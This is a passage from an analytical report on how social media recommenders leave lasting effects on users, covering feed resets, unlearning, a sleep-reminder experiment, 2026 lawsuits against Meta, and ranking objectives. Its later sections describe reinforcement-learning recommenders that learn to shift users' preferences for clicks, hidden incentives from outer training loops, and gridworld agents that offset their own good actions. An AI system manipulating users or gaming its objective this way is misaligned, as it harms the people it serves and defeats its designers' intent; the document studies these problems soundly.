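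In this model, the barrier depends on how heavily the recommender weights old behavior. If the latest response had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, five presses would be enough, but a few careless taps could also erase an interest the viewer wanted to keep. A separate control that blocks a topic until the viewer unblocks it would avoid this trade-off.

Retraining a feed may be harder for a viewer than for researchers using test accounts. The researchers could reject a topic every time it appeared, but a viewer who still finds fasting clips hard to skip will sometimes watch one to the end.

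### Starting the feed again

Instagram offers a more drastic remedy. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset*, users can clear their recommended content in Explore, Reels and Feed with a few taps. The app then begins to personalize recommendations again, based on the content and accounts they interact with. During the reset, users can also review the accounts they follow and unfollow any they no longer want. TikTok has a similar control that refreshes the "For You" feed as if the user had just signed up.

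The offer to review followed accounts matters because those accounts may sustain an effect after the ranking changes, as the experiment on X suggests. If the viewer in the fasting example skips this step, they will still follow all four accounts.

A reset also doesn't restore the earlier feed. Suppose the viewer had used the app for three years before seeing the first fasting clip, and the recommender's estimates reflected an interest in chess and Korean cooking. The reset deletes those estimates along with the one for fasting, and the viewer gets a new user's feed. A platform that stored dated copies of its estimates could let users return to the feed they had in, say, January.

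Recommendations after a reset depend on the viewer. The bots that switched from far-right to centrist videos soon got centrist recommendations on YouTube because their instructions had changed. But a reset doesn't change a person's tastes or bedtime, so the recommender can soon learn them again.

### Removing a user's data from a model

Clearing a user's history doesn't remove what the ranking model has already learned from it. Machine unlearning aims to remove that influence so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the user's data.

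The surest method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch, but a large platform can't do that every time somebody asks. One way to save work is to split the training data into parts, train a smaller model on each, and combine their predictions. With 20 parts, a request from one user means retraining only one of the smaller models, or 5% of the whole. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 30 users make requests on the same day and their data are spread at random, engineers will on average have to retrain

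20 × (1 − 0.95^30) = 15.7

of the 20 models. Splitting the data also tends to make recommendations worse, because a recommender learns from similarities between users, and it can't learn directly from two similar users whose data are in different parts.

A quicker method estimates how much a user's data changed the model's parameters and reverses that change. This leaves some error, so engineers have to check the result. They can compare the model's predictions with those of a model retrained without the data, but this requires the retraining they wanted to avoid, so they usually do it only in tests. They can also have an attacker try to tell the records of deleted users from records never used in training. If the attacker does no better than chance, the model passes, though a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Third, they can check whether the recommendations remain good for everyone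 else.

Even a model that passes all three may keep an indirect trace. If the viewer's responses led the model to recommend fasting clips to other people, those people's responses are in the training data, and the viewer's request doesn't cover them.

Unlearning can protect privacy, and removing many people's responses at once may change what the model recommends to others. But it doesn't erase the viewer's memory of the advice or undo their late bedtime.

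### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Platforms sometimes try to change the user's behavior directly. One of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, did so in spring 2022 with a campaign against late-night viewing. It asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. Luo and colleagues studied the results as a randomized experiment.

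From April 29 to May 6, the platform gave a random 10% of its users a higher chance of seeing these reminders. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder video:

score = usual score + b

The platform did not tell the researchers how large the bonus, b, was. The bonus disappeared once a user had been shown a reminder, so it could add at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day. About 18.5% of the 100,000 people who were eligible for the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the 100,000 who were not.

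| Outcome | Difference during the campaign | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% through week 6, then no clear difference |
| Live-stream viewing | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The campaign therefore had the opposite effect from the one the platform had publicly intended. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups would have differed this much anyway, and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect. The figures are averages across everyone eligible for the bonus, most of whom never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the bonus, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. But the baseline for that percentage includes the third of users who were never on the app at night. Compared with typical late-night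 users, the rise is closer to 60%, which is still large for one short video.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The bonus made it show them these videos, and it updated its estimate when they responded. After the campaign, it showed them more of what similar viewers enjoy. The share of games in the feed rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% and stayed there for the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about books fell from 1.26% to about 1.23%.

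The researchers tested other explanations. After the reminders, people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind. If the reminders had simply advertised celebrities, the increase should have been limited to celebrity videos and closely related ones. The app's recommendations, however, did shift toward subjects related to celebrities. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change, so people had probably not just grown fonder of the app.

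This is good evidence that the recommender contributed to the lasting effect, but the researchers could not inspect the model. One of their tests is weak. They expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, and the estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. The changes in the feed might also have another cause. If the app's late-night feeds usually contain more games, people who stay up later will see more games even if the model hasn't changed.

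Habit may also have helped the rise in late-night use last. In a separate weekly analysis, late-night use was up 13.8% in the campaign week and 3.6% eight weeks later, which implies that the effect had a half-life of about four weeks. That is close to the 4.5 weeks estimated for the phone habit in the payment experiment, so the duration alone can't show whether the effect remained in the model, in the viewers or in both.

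In either case, the effect outlasted the campaign. Luo and colleagues recommend evaluating such campaigns over a longer period and measuring how the recommender responds as well as how users respond. A platform could also exclude responses to a health campaign from its ranking model's training data. Locking the app overnight would avoid the problem more simply, because users would have no videos to respond to.

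### What US courts have ordered

Lawsuits offer means of reversing harm that users and engineers lack, mainly money and enforceable orders. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman sued over harm to her mental health, and the Los Angeles case ended in a verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026. According to iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like*, the jury found that her use of Instagram and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in her problems. This finding doesn't mean that the apps were the only cause, or that she would have been well without them.

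The jury awarded $3 million to compensate the plaintiff for her injuries and another $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%, which makes Meta's share $4.2 million (Fortune, 2026). As of April, the judge had not entered a final judgment.

New Mexico's 2023 lawsuit against Meta concerned a whole population. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a jury found the company had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health and returned a $375 million verdict. On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, ruling that its platforms were a public nuisance. TechRadar's *Meta is officially labeled as a 'public nuisance'* reports that he likened Meta to a factory emitting "noxious pollution".

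Abatement, the remedy for a nuisance, aims to end or clean up a harmful condition instead of compensating each person it has hurt. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), which draws on reporting by CNBC, reports that $420 million of the fund, or 74%, is for treatment. The rest pays for work such as prevention, screening and referrals.

The order does more to address existing harm than to change what Meta's algorithms recommend. The state had asked for changes to the recommender, but the Piñon Post reports that Judge Biedscheid did not require them, because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge did require Meta to keep improving how it identifies users under 13 and to make it easier to report them. Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, adds that Meta must delete certain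 accounts and personal data.

Meta said that it would appeal, that it works to keep users safe, and that its critics misrepresent the facts.

### The settlement of August 2026

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and ended eight days later without a verdict when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, making it enforceable as a court order (PPC Land, 2026). Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement is not evidence that its apps caused the harms the states alleged. Meta has six months to make the product changes and ten years to pay.

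Some terms become stricter if Meta's competitors TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules and take on comparable payments. The table combines the terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) with the payments described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

| Term | Meta alone | If competitors follow |
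|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. Meta will also hide like counts from teenagers, silence their notifications at night and during school hours, and let them choose a feed that isn't personalized.

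The evidence on habits gives some support to the time limits, because lower use seems to last only as long as something keeps it low, and these limits stay in place. But a two-hour limit on Meta's apps would mostly restrict unusually heavy users, since the students in the Ghent trial averaged 84 minutes a day on social media before it began. The overnight block may matter more. If the viewer in the fasting example is 16 and watches on Instagram, the block will stop the viewing at midnight, but it won't end the viewer's interest in fasting.

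Critics argue that the settlement leaves the source of the problem alone. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) points out that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, which depends on holding people's attention. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement doesn't address infinite scroll, the design that makes a feed endless. Unless a teenager chooses the other feed, Meta can still rank posts by the responses it predicts. Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the deal weaker than what his state won.

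On the other hand, Meta agreed to terms that a court might not have been able to impose. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes critics who object for this reason, doubting that some of the terms would survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had required them. Biedscheid had a similar worry about algorithms three weeks earlier. For now, a settlement may be the easiest way for an American state to change how a platform works, but only in ways the company is willing to accept.

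An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. If so, outside researchers won't be able to use them to learn whether teenagers who spend less time on Instagram sleep better or move to another app.

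Meta's main public reply is that the protections "will only be truly effective" if those other apps adopt them too, as it wrote in an open letter to TikTok and YouTube. Meta has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, and Kelly Stonelake, a former employee who now campaigns for children's safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms could give Meta leverage over them. But the 2020 deactivation trial is evidence for Meta's argument, because people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. TikTok and YouTube did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

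The settlement also leaves in place thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

The European Commission's case against Meta is at an earlier stage. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2026, which Meta can contest before the Commission decides. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to end a breach. The fine goes to the public budget, and users who want compensation have to seek it separately under national law.

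### What money can restore

Money can fully reverse a purely financial loss. If a viewer spent $200 on useless supplements, a payment of $200 plus interest puts them back where they were. For most of the other effects, money helps only by paying for something such as treatment.

Treatment can restore part of the user state, but while new people keep falling ill, its effect on a population lasts only as long as the funding. Suppose 100 young people in a state develop a serious problem each month, and 5% of those affected recover each month. The number affected levels off when recoveries equal new cases:

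100 / 0.05 = 2,000

If a fund pays for treatment that doubles the recovery rate, the number falls to 1,000, then climbs back toward 2,000 once the money runs out. A change to the feed that prevented half of the new cases would also reduce the number to 1,000 and keep it there as long as the change remained. Doing both would reduce it to 500. These figures are invented, but they show why paying for treatment without changing the product could leave New Mexico with a permanent expense.

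Unlike prevention, treatment can help people who are already ill. A court that could choose only one of the two would have to weigh their needs against those of people who may fall ill later. The $12 billion in guaranteed payments under the August settlement can fund mental health programs and after-school and summer activities. California's share is earmarked for preventing or remedying harms to young people associated with social media, but its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

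Payments could also prevent harm by making it expensive. At most, the multistate settlement will cost Meta an average of $1.7 billion a year for ten years. But the amount is mostly fixed in advance, so it won't depend on how much damage Meta's recommender does. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants companies to have obligations tied to results measured by someone other than Meta. A payment that rose with the number of teenagers who reported being harmed would give the company a reason to change the ranking itself.

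No payment can return lost time or bring back a child who has died, and delay makes some other losses harder to repair. Someone who developed an eating disorder at 15, when the states sued in 2023, turns 18 in 2026. They will be in their late twenties when the last payments arrive, too old for most of the youth programs the money can fund.

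## Why an engagement objective leaves lasting effects out

Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. A recommender built to maximize engagement can cause lasting harm without scoring any worse on that objective. Treatment funds and time limits do not change the objective.

### From engagement to lasting change

The argument starts from the claim that content changes users. Experiments support this for habits of use, belief in repeated statements and the accounts people follow, although many of the average effects are small or fade. Changed users then respond differently. For example, someone used to watching at one in the morning opens the app more often at that hour.

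The next claim is that the objective counts these responses but gives the change itself no value. Write u for the user state, c for the content shown and r for the response. A recommender that looks ahead over T evenings maximizes

r(u₁, c₁) + r(u₂, c₂) + … + r(u_T, c_T)

Each evening's content helps determine the next evening's user state, but that state affects the total only through the user's responses. If the viewer in the fasting example starts skipping breakfast but watches as much as before, the total stays the same. A harmful lasting change therefore lowers the total only if it reduces later responses, and if it increases them, it counts as a success.

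A real sleep campaign that kept people awake failed as a health intervention but raised total use of the app, the platform's central business metric. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover tastes that their recommenders have missed.

Platforms' ranking objectives usually include more than engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most platforms weigh item quality, and five of the seven said they already surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. These surveys help with content that people regret immediately, but less with a slow preference shift, because they reach people after their tastes have changed. The singer who gave up her choir for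 a video app might well answer that tonight's videos were worth her time.

### Drift that nobody planned

A short-sighted recommender picks whatever should get the best response now and ignores the effect on later responses. It can still change people by accident. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study this with a simple model. They represent a person's taste as an arrow of length 1 and each item as another. The affinity between them is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the person sees an item,

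new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

Here η (eta) sets how easily the person is influenced. Suppose the app has only fasting clips and cooking clips, η is 0.2, and a viewer's taste is 0.20 for fasting and 0.98 for cooking. One fasting clip raises the fasting part to 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24 and leaves the cooking part at 0.98. Rescaling then changes the two parts to about 0.24 and 0.97. The table shows what happens if the app keeps showing fasting clips.

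| Fasting clips seen | Taste for fasting | Taste for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

After 20 clips, the viewer likes fasting clips as much as they used to like cooking clips. An objective that counts responses gives almost the same score to showing cooking clips at the start as to showing fasting clips at the end. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, in this model, a recommender can make a person strongly like any item they already like even slightly by repeating it often enough. Showing them an item they slightly dislike moves their taste away from it.

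A short-sighted recommender with an accurate estimate of this viewer's tastes would start with cooking. But if its only data on the viewer was one finished clip about fasting, it might start with fasting, and the viewer's tastes could then shift until the mistaken estimate became correct.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) adds a recommender that learns as the user changes. In its model, users become slightly keener on what they already like and slightly more averse to what they don't, and the recommender adjusts its estimates to match. The paper proves that preferences stay constant only if the user has none, and that even this state is unstable because any slight preference grows. In the simulations, users who leaned toward problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalog. Ordinary items that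 matched the users' initial tastes led them to it.

Recommenders can change users' tastes even when their designers assume those tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes such a recommender and finds that under some conditions it still learns what people like. But it also shifts their tastes, and it can polarize them if it relies too heavily on recommendations that have worked so far instead of trying others.

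All of these results come from mathematics or simulation, and they depend on the assumption that recommendations draw people's tastes toward the content or reinforce existing tastes. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect. The simulated users also have no friends, school or job to influence them. The models explain how drift could happen, but can't show how much happens on a real platform.

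Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a field test on Facebook. They identified people for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which the platform allows. For about 37,000 of these people, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the feeds of a similar group unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw less of this material and engaged more, with likes, comments and other interactions rising by up to 2%. But the test measured only what people saw and did, so it doesn't show whether their tastes had drifted beforehand or moved back.

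### Systems that gain from changing people

A long-horizon recommender maximizes the total response to a series of recommendations. Engineers usually build one with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which lead to the most reward over time. Such a system can accept a worse response now to get better ones later, so it may gain from changing the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering when it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition doesn't require intention or an explicit model of the user's opinions.

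One experiment tested the idea on simulated users who each received 30 political posts. The recommender could choose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each post, and was rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, an effect that some studies of real social media users have reported.

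Showing this user one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3. If the 20 remaining recommendations will all be left-wing posts, showing the right-wing post still increases total expected clicks as long as it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 0.3 / 20, or 1.5 percentage points. A recommender that maximizes only immediate clicks would never show it.

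The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the series finding out what left-wing users liked, and the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. By the second half, these users had become more partisan, and the system showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't usefully change centrists' preferences, so it showed them what they already liked.

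A much cruder policy, which chose at random for the first third of the series and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Good results therefore did not require much tampering, but the system learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it. They built the polarizing effect into the simulation, which they acknowledge is far simpler than a real platform. The result shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect where one exists.

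*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports another simulation, in which a long-horizon policy scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had after it shifted them, but −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences.

Platforms already use recommenders that optimize for more than the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes one that maximizes engagement over a whole session. In a test on a video platform with 40 million users, it raised the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% over a policy that optimized only one step ahead. Kuaishou tested a policy that accounts for the longer-term relationship between viewers and authors on 20% of its users, and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention, the share of people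 who keep using the app. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested a ranking model trained to bring people back to posts they had saved, with about 12 million users in each group.

These gains don't show whether the systems succeeded by finding what people wanted or by changing it. Most lasting effects also take longer than a single session to develop, so a recommender that optimizes only for engagement within a session gets little reward for changing someone's tastes over several months.

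### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that keeping a recommender short-sighted to avoid this problem is harder than it sounds. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it, for example because its training ignores later rewards. Changing the training method can lead the system to act on the incentive even if the objective stays the same.

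The researchers tested this with a small game in which "cooperating" took half a point from a learner immediately and gave it one point on the next step. They trained the learners to maximize only the immediate reward, so the learners should not have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate gained points from their own earlier choices, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them.

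Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers built this influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop can increase it.

A company that tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most return visits may be running a similar outer loop. If one version happens to strengthen people's habit of late-night viewing, it could win the test even though no engineer wanted that habit and the ranking model optimizes only for the next click. This is an inference from a toy experiment, and it depends on the test lasting long enough for the habit to affect the results.

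### What short tests can detect

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed about such tests at a workshop. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and over 100,000 tests a year, and a typical test lasts from three days to three months. Companies care about results over quarters and years, so they have to extrapolate from these short tests.

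The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence. Companies run few long tests and usually stop tests early if the effects are very large.

An effect can change greatly in size without changing direction. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, a one-week test detects only about 15% of the long-term effect and a two-week test about 28%.

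The best-known reassuring figure on how well short tests predict longer ones comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 1,098 changes to Netflix's recommendations with the existing versions. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days. The prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data in about 95% of cases.

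However, about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The 14-day prediction identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the full data. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes the prediction more likely to agree with the 63-day result. But the prediction never favored a change that turned out to have a significant negative effect.

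The effect of a change sometimes reverses over time, especially when the change affects the quality of content. Facebook kept a holdout (a group of users who don't receive a change that others get) whose ranking formula had fewer quality terms. The largest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, the holdout users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the holdout's level after three months.

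### Surrogate metrics

Because companies can't run every test for two years, they use surrogate metrics, which are short-term measurements that predict a long-term result. The simplest uses the early effect on the same outcome:

predicted long-term effect = k × short-term effect

The company can estimate k from past tests that ran longer. If effects on viewing time have typically doubled between the first week and the sixth month, k is 2, and a gain of 1% in the first week predicts a gain of 2% after six months. More elaborate versions combine several measurements, but Sigerson and colleagues report that they are harder to explain and often do little better than the simple one.

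In the standard theory, short-term measurements are a valid surrogate for a long-term result only if they capture every way a change affects that result. A habit that forms in the third month may not show up in measurements from the first week. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term result once engineers try to raise it directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that knows engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and so sends people a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but it might no longer predict engagement on day 60.

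Even a perfect surrogate predicts only the outcome the company chose, which in these studies is a business result such as viewing time, revenue or the number of daily users. In the fasting example, two weeks of viewing might exactly predict six months of viewing without indicating whether the viewer is eating. The finding that effects seldom change direction is therefore only weak evidence that they are harmless. If a change increases viewing by weakening people's control over their bedtime, it will look like an improvement in both short and long tests.

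Platforms could measure well-being directly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Even an effect that large takes about 6,300 survey respondents in each group to detect reliably. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 ranking change and found no difference in general well-being compared with a six-month holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such results don't show that platforms have no effect, because tests on individuals miss how a ranking change affects publishers.

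### Whether losing users disciplines a platform

Defenders of engagement objectives can reply that a platform needs people to come back, and people will leave if a feed makes them miserable, so a company that plans far enough ahead will avoid harming them. The Facebook and YouTube tests support this for clickbait and trashy videos, which attracted people for a few weeks and then drove some of them away or reduced their use. For harms of this kind, longer tests and better surrogates would protect users as well as profits.

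A longer planning horizon doesn't prevent harm when a change to the recommender both harms people and keeps them coming back. It gives the company more reason to keep the change. A late-night viewing habit can deprive someone of sleep and bring them back every night. A viewer who develops an eating disorder may watch more fasting clips than before. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even if they say afterwards that they don't like it.

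A platform may lose some users without losing total engagement. If a change drives away 2% of users and the rest watch 5% more, total viewing rises by 2.9% (0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029). The users who leave may be the ones the change harmed most. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader, and this did not make the recommender less accurate.

Leaving is also a weak remedy for people who can't easily leave, such as a teenager whose friends all use the app or a cook who earns her living there. For some irreversible harms, it comes too late. If a child dies after copying a recommended challenge, the platform loses one user out of hundreds of millions, a change too small to show up in any retention metric. And people who have never used the platform, as may be true of many victims of the violence in Myanmar, can't leave it.

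## Penalties and limits on lasting influence

A platform could make lasting effects count by giving them a value in the score. The simplest correction subtracts an item's expected future harm. Suppose an item does h units of harm in its first week, a share ρ of the harm carries over from each week to the next, and γ is a weekly discount that makes later harm count slightly less. The harm in successive weeks is then worth h, γρh, (γρ)²h and so on, which adds up to h / (1 − γρ). The corrected score is

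score = predicted engagement − weekly harm ÷ (1 − γρ)

In the table, γ is 0.99. Item A has a predicted engagement of 1.0 and causes 0.02 units of harm in its first week. Item B has a predicted engagement of 0.9 and causes no harm.

| Weekly carry-over rate (ρ) | Half-life | Total harm from A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.81 | 3.3 weeks | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
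| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 1.005 | −0.005 | 0.90 |
| 1 | never halves | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.90 |

The ranking of A and B reverses near ρ = 0.81. A should rank first if the harm fades as fast as the effect of a presidential television advertisement, which has a half-life of four days, and B should rank first if it fades like the phone habit in the payment experiment, which has a half-life of 4.5 weeks. The platform can hardly determine from a short test whether an item's ρ is above or below 0.81. Two weeks after exposure, 56% of an effect remains if ρ is 0.75 and 76% if ρ is 0.87, so the platform would need to measure a small effect very precisely to choose the right order.

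The discount factor γ determines how heavily a permanent effect is penalized. With γ at 0.99, permanent harm counts as 100 weeks of harm, and at 0.999 it counts as 1,000. No experiment can settle which value is right, because the choice is a judgment about how much a person's later life matters. Someone also has to decide how many clicks would offset a week of lost sleep.

### A harm penalty that changes nothing

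Even an accurate harm term can be useless if the recommender treats users' tastes as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove this for a recommender that never shows harmful items. In their model, the user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and finds something elsewhere, which may be harmful. The recommender maximizes

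chance of a click − β × chance of harm

where β is the weight on harm. The chance of harm is the chance that the user ignores the recommendations, multiplied by the harmful share of what the user picks instead. The table works through two made-up clips with β = 10.

| | Chance of a click | Harmful share of other choices | Chance of harm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip X, fixed tastes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
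| Clip Y, fixed tastes | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Clip X, changing tastes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0 |
| Clip Y, changing tastes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

If the model assumes that users' tastes are fixed, X, the clip with the most clicks, also keeps users away from harmful items most often, so it is the best choice for any value of β. Once the model accounts for X drawing users toward harmful material and Y drawing them away from it, Y is the best choice.

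Frequent retraining doesn't solve this. Chee and colleagues prove that a system can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy if it alternates between picking the best items for users' current tastes and updating its estimate of those tastes. At every step, it still picks items as if they won't change users' tastes.

The researchers, half of whom worked at Meta, tested a policy that does plan for changing tastes. For each of five genres, they took 100 films and 100 users from MovieLens, a collection of movie ratings. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on IMDb, a film database, rated it "Severe" in any category. Compared with a policy that assumed fixed tastes, the new one lowered the chance of harm by 15 to 31%, depending on the genre, and got more clicks in all five. The paper's headline improvement of 77% is less informative because it compares the new policy with a recommender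 that picks films at random.

The experiment took people's tastes from real ratings, but nobody watched a film for it, and it modeled changes in taste by assuming that people grow to like what they choose. The policy reduces harm by steering people's tastes toward films unlike the harmful ones, so a platform that used it would be influencing its users on purpose.

### Keeping earlier states within reach

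The methods so far need a measure of harm. Researchers who study AI agents have looked for penalties that work without one, because designers can't list everything an agent might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world that the designers use for comparison. One way to measure deviation from it is by how hard it would be to return. But this measure reaches its maximum once the agent can't return, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. A feed would have this problem from the first clip, since even a trivial clip leaves a new memory that keeps the viewer from returning to the baseline.

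Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach later. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across these states, compared with the baseline. To apply it to a feed, suppose a viewer is in one of four states and would keep varied tastes without the recommender. The table shows how many weeks it takes to move from one state to another.

| From | To varied tastes | To mostly cooking | To fasting only | To an eating disorder | Penalty |
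|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tastes | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly cooking | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0.115 |
| Fasting only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0.274 |

Let the reachability of a state be 0.95 raised to the number of weeks needed to reach it. Moving the viewer to fasting clips cuts the reachability of varied tastes from 1 to 0.36 and of cooking from 0.81 to 0.36. The other two states become easier to reach, and increases count as zero, so the penalty averaged over the four states is (0.64 + 0.46) / 4, or about 0.27. Cooking clips get a smaller penalty because the viewer can easily lose interest in them.

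This is the right order, but more than a quarter of the penalty on cooking arises because cooking makes an eating disorder *harder* to reach. The formula values every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by human feedback, which would fix this example, but then someone would again have to decide which user states are good.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues show this in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. A recommender with this baseline would have an incentive to stop a teenager's tastes from maturing.

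Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a gridworld test of this baseline, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, where it would have broken. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because they were penalized for departing from the baseline and an intact vase was a departure. Researchers call this offsetting. A recommender that was rewarded for helping someone go to bed earlier might then draw them back into late viewing.

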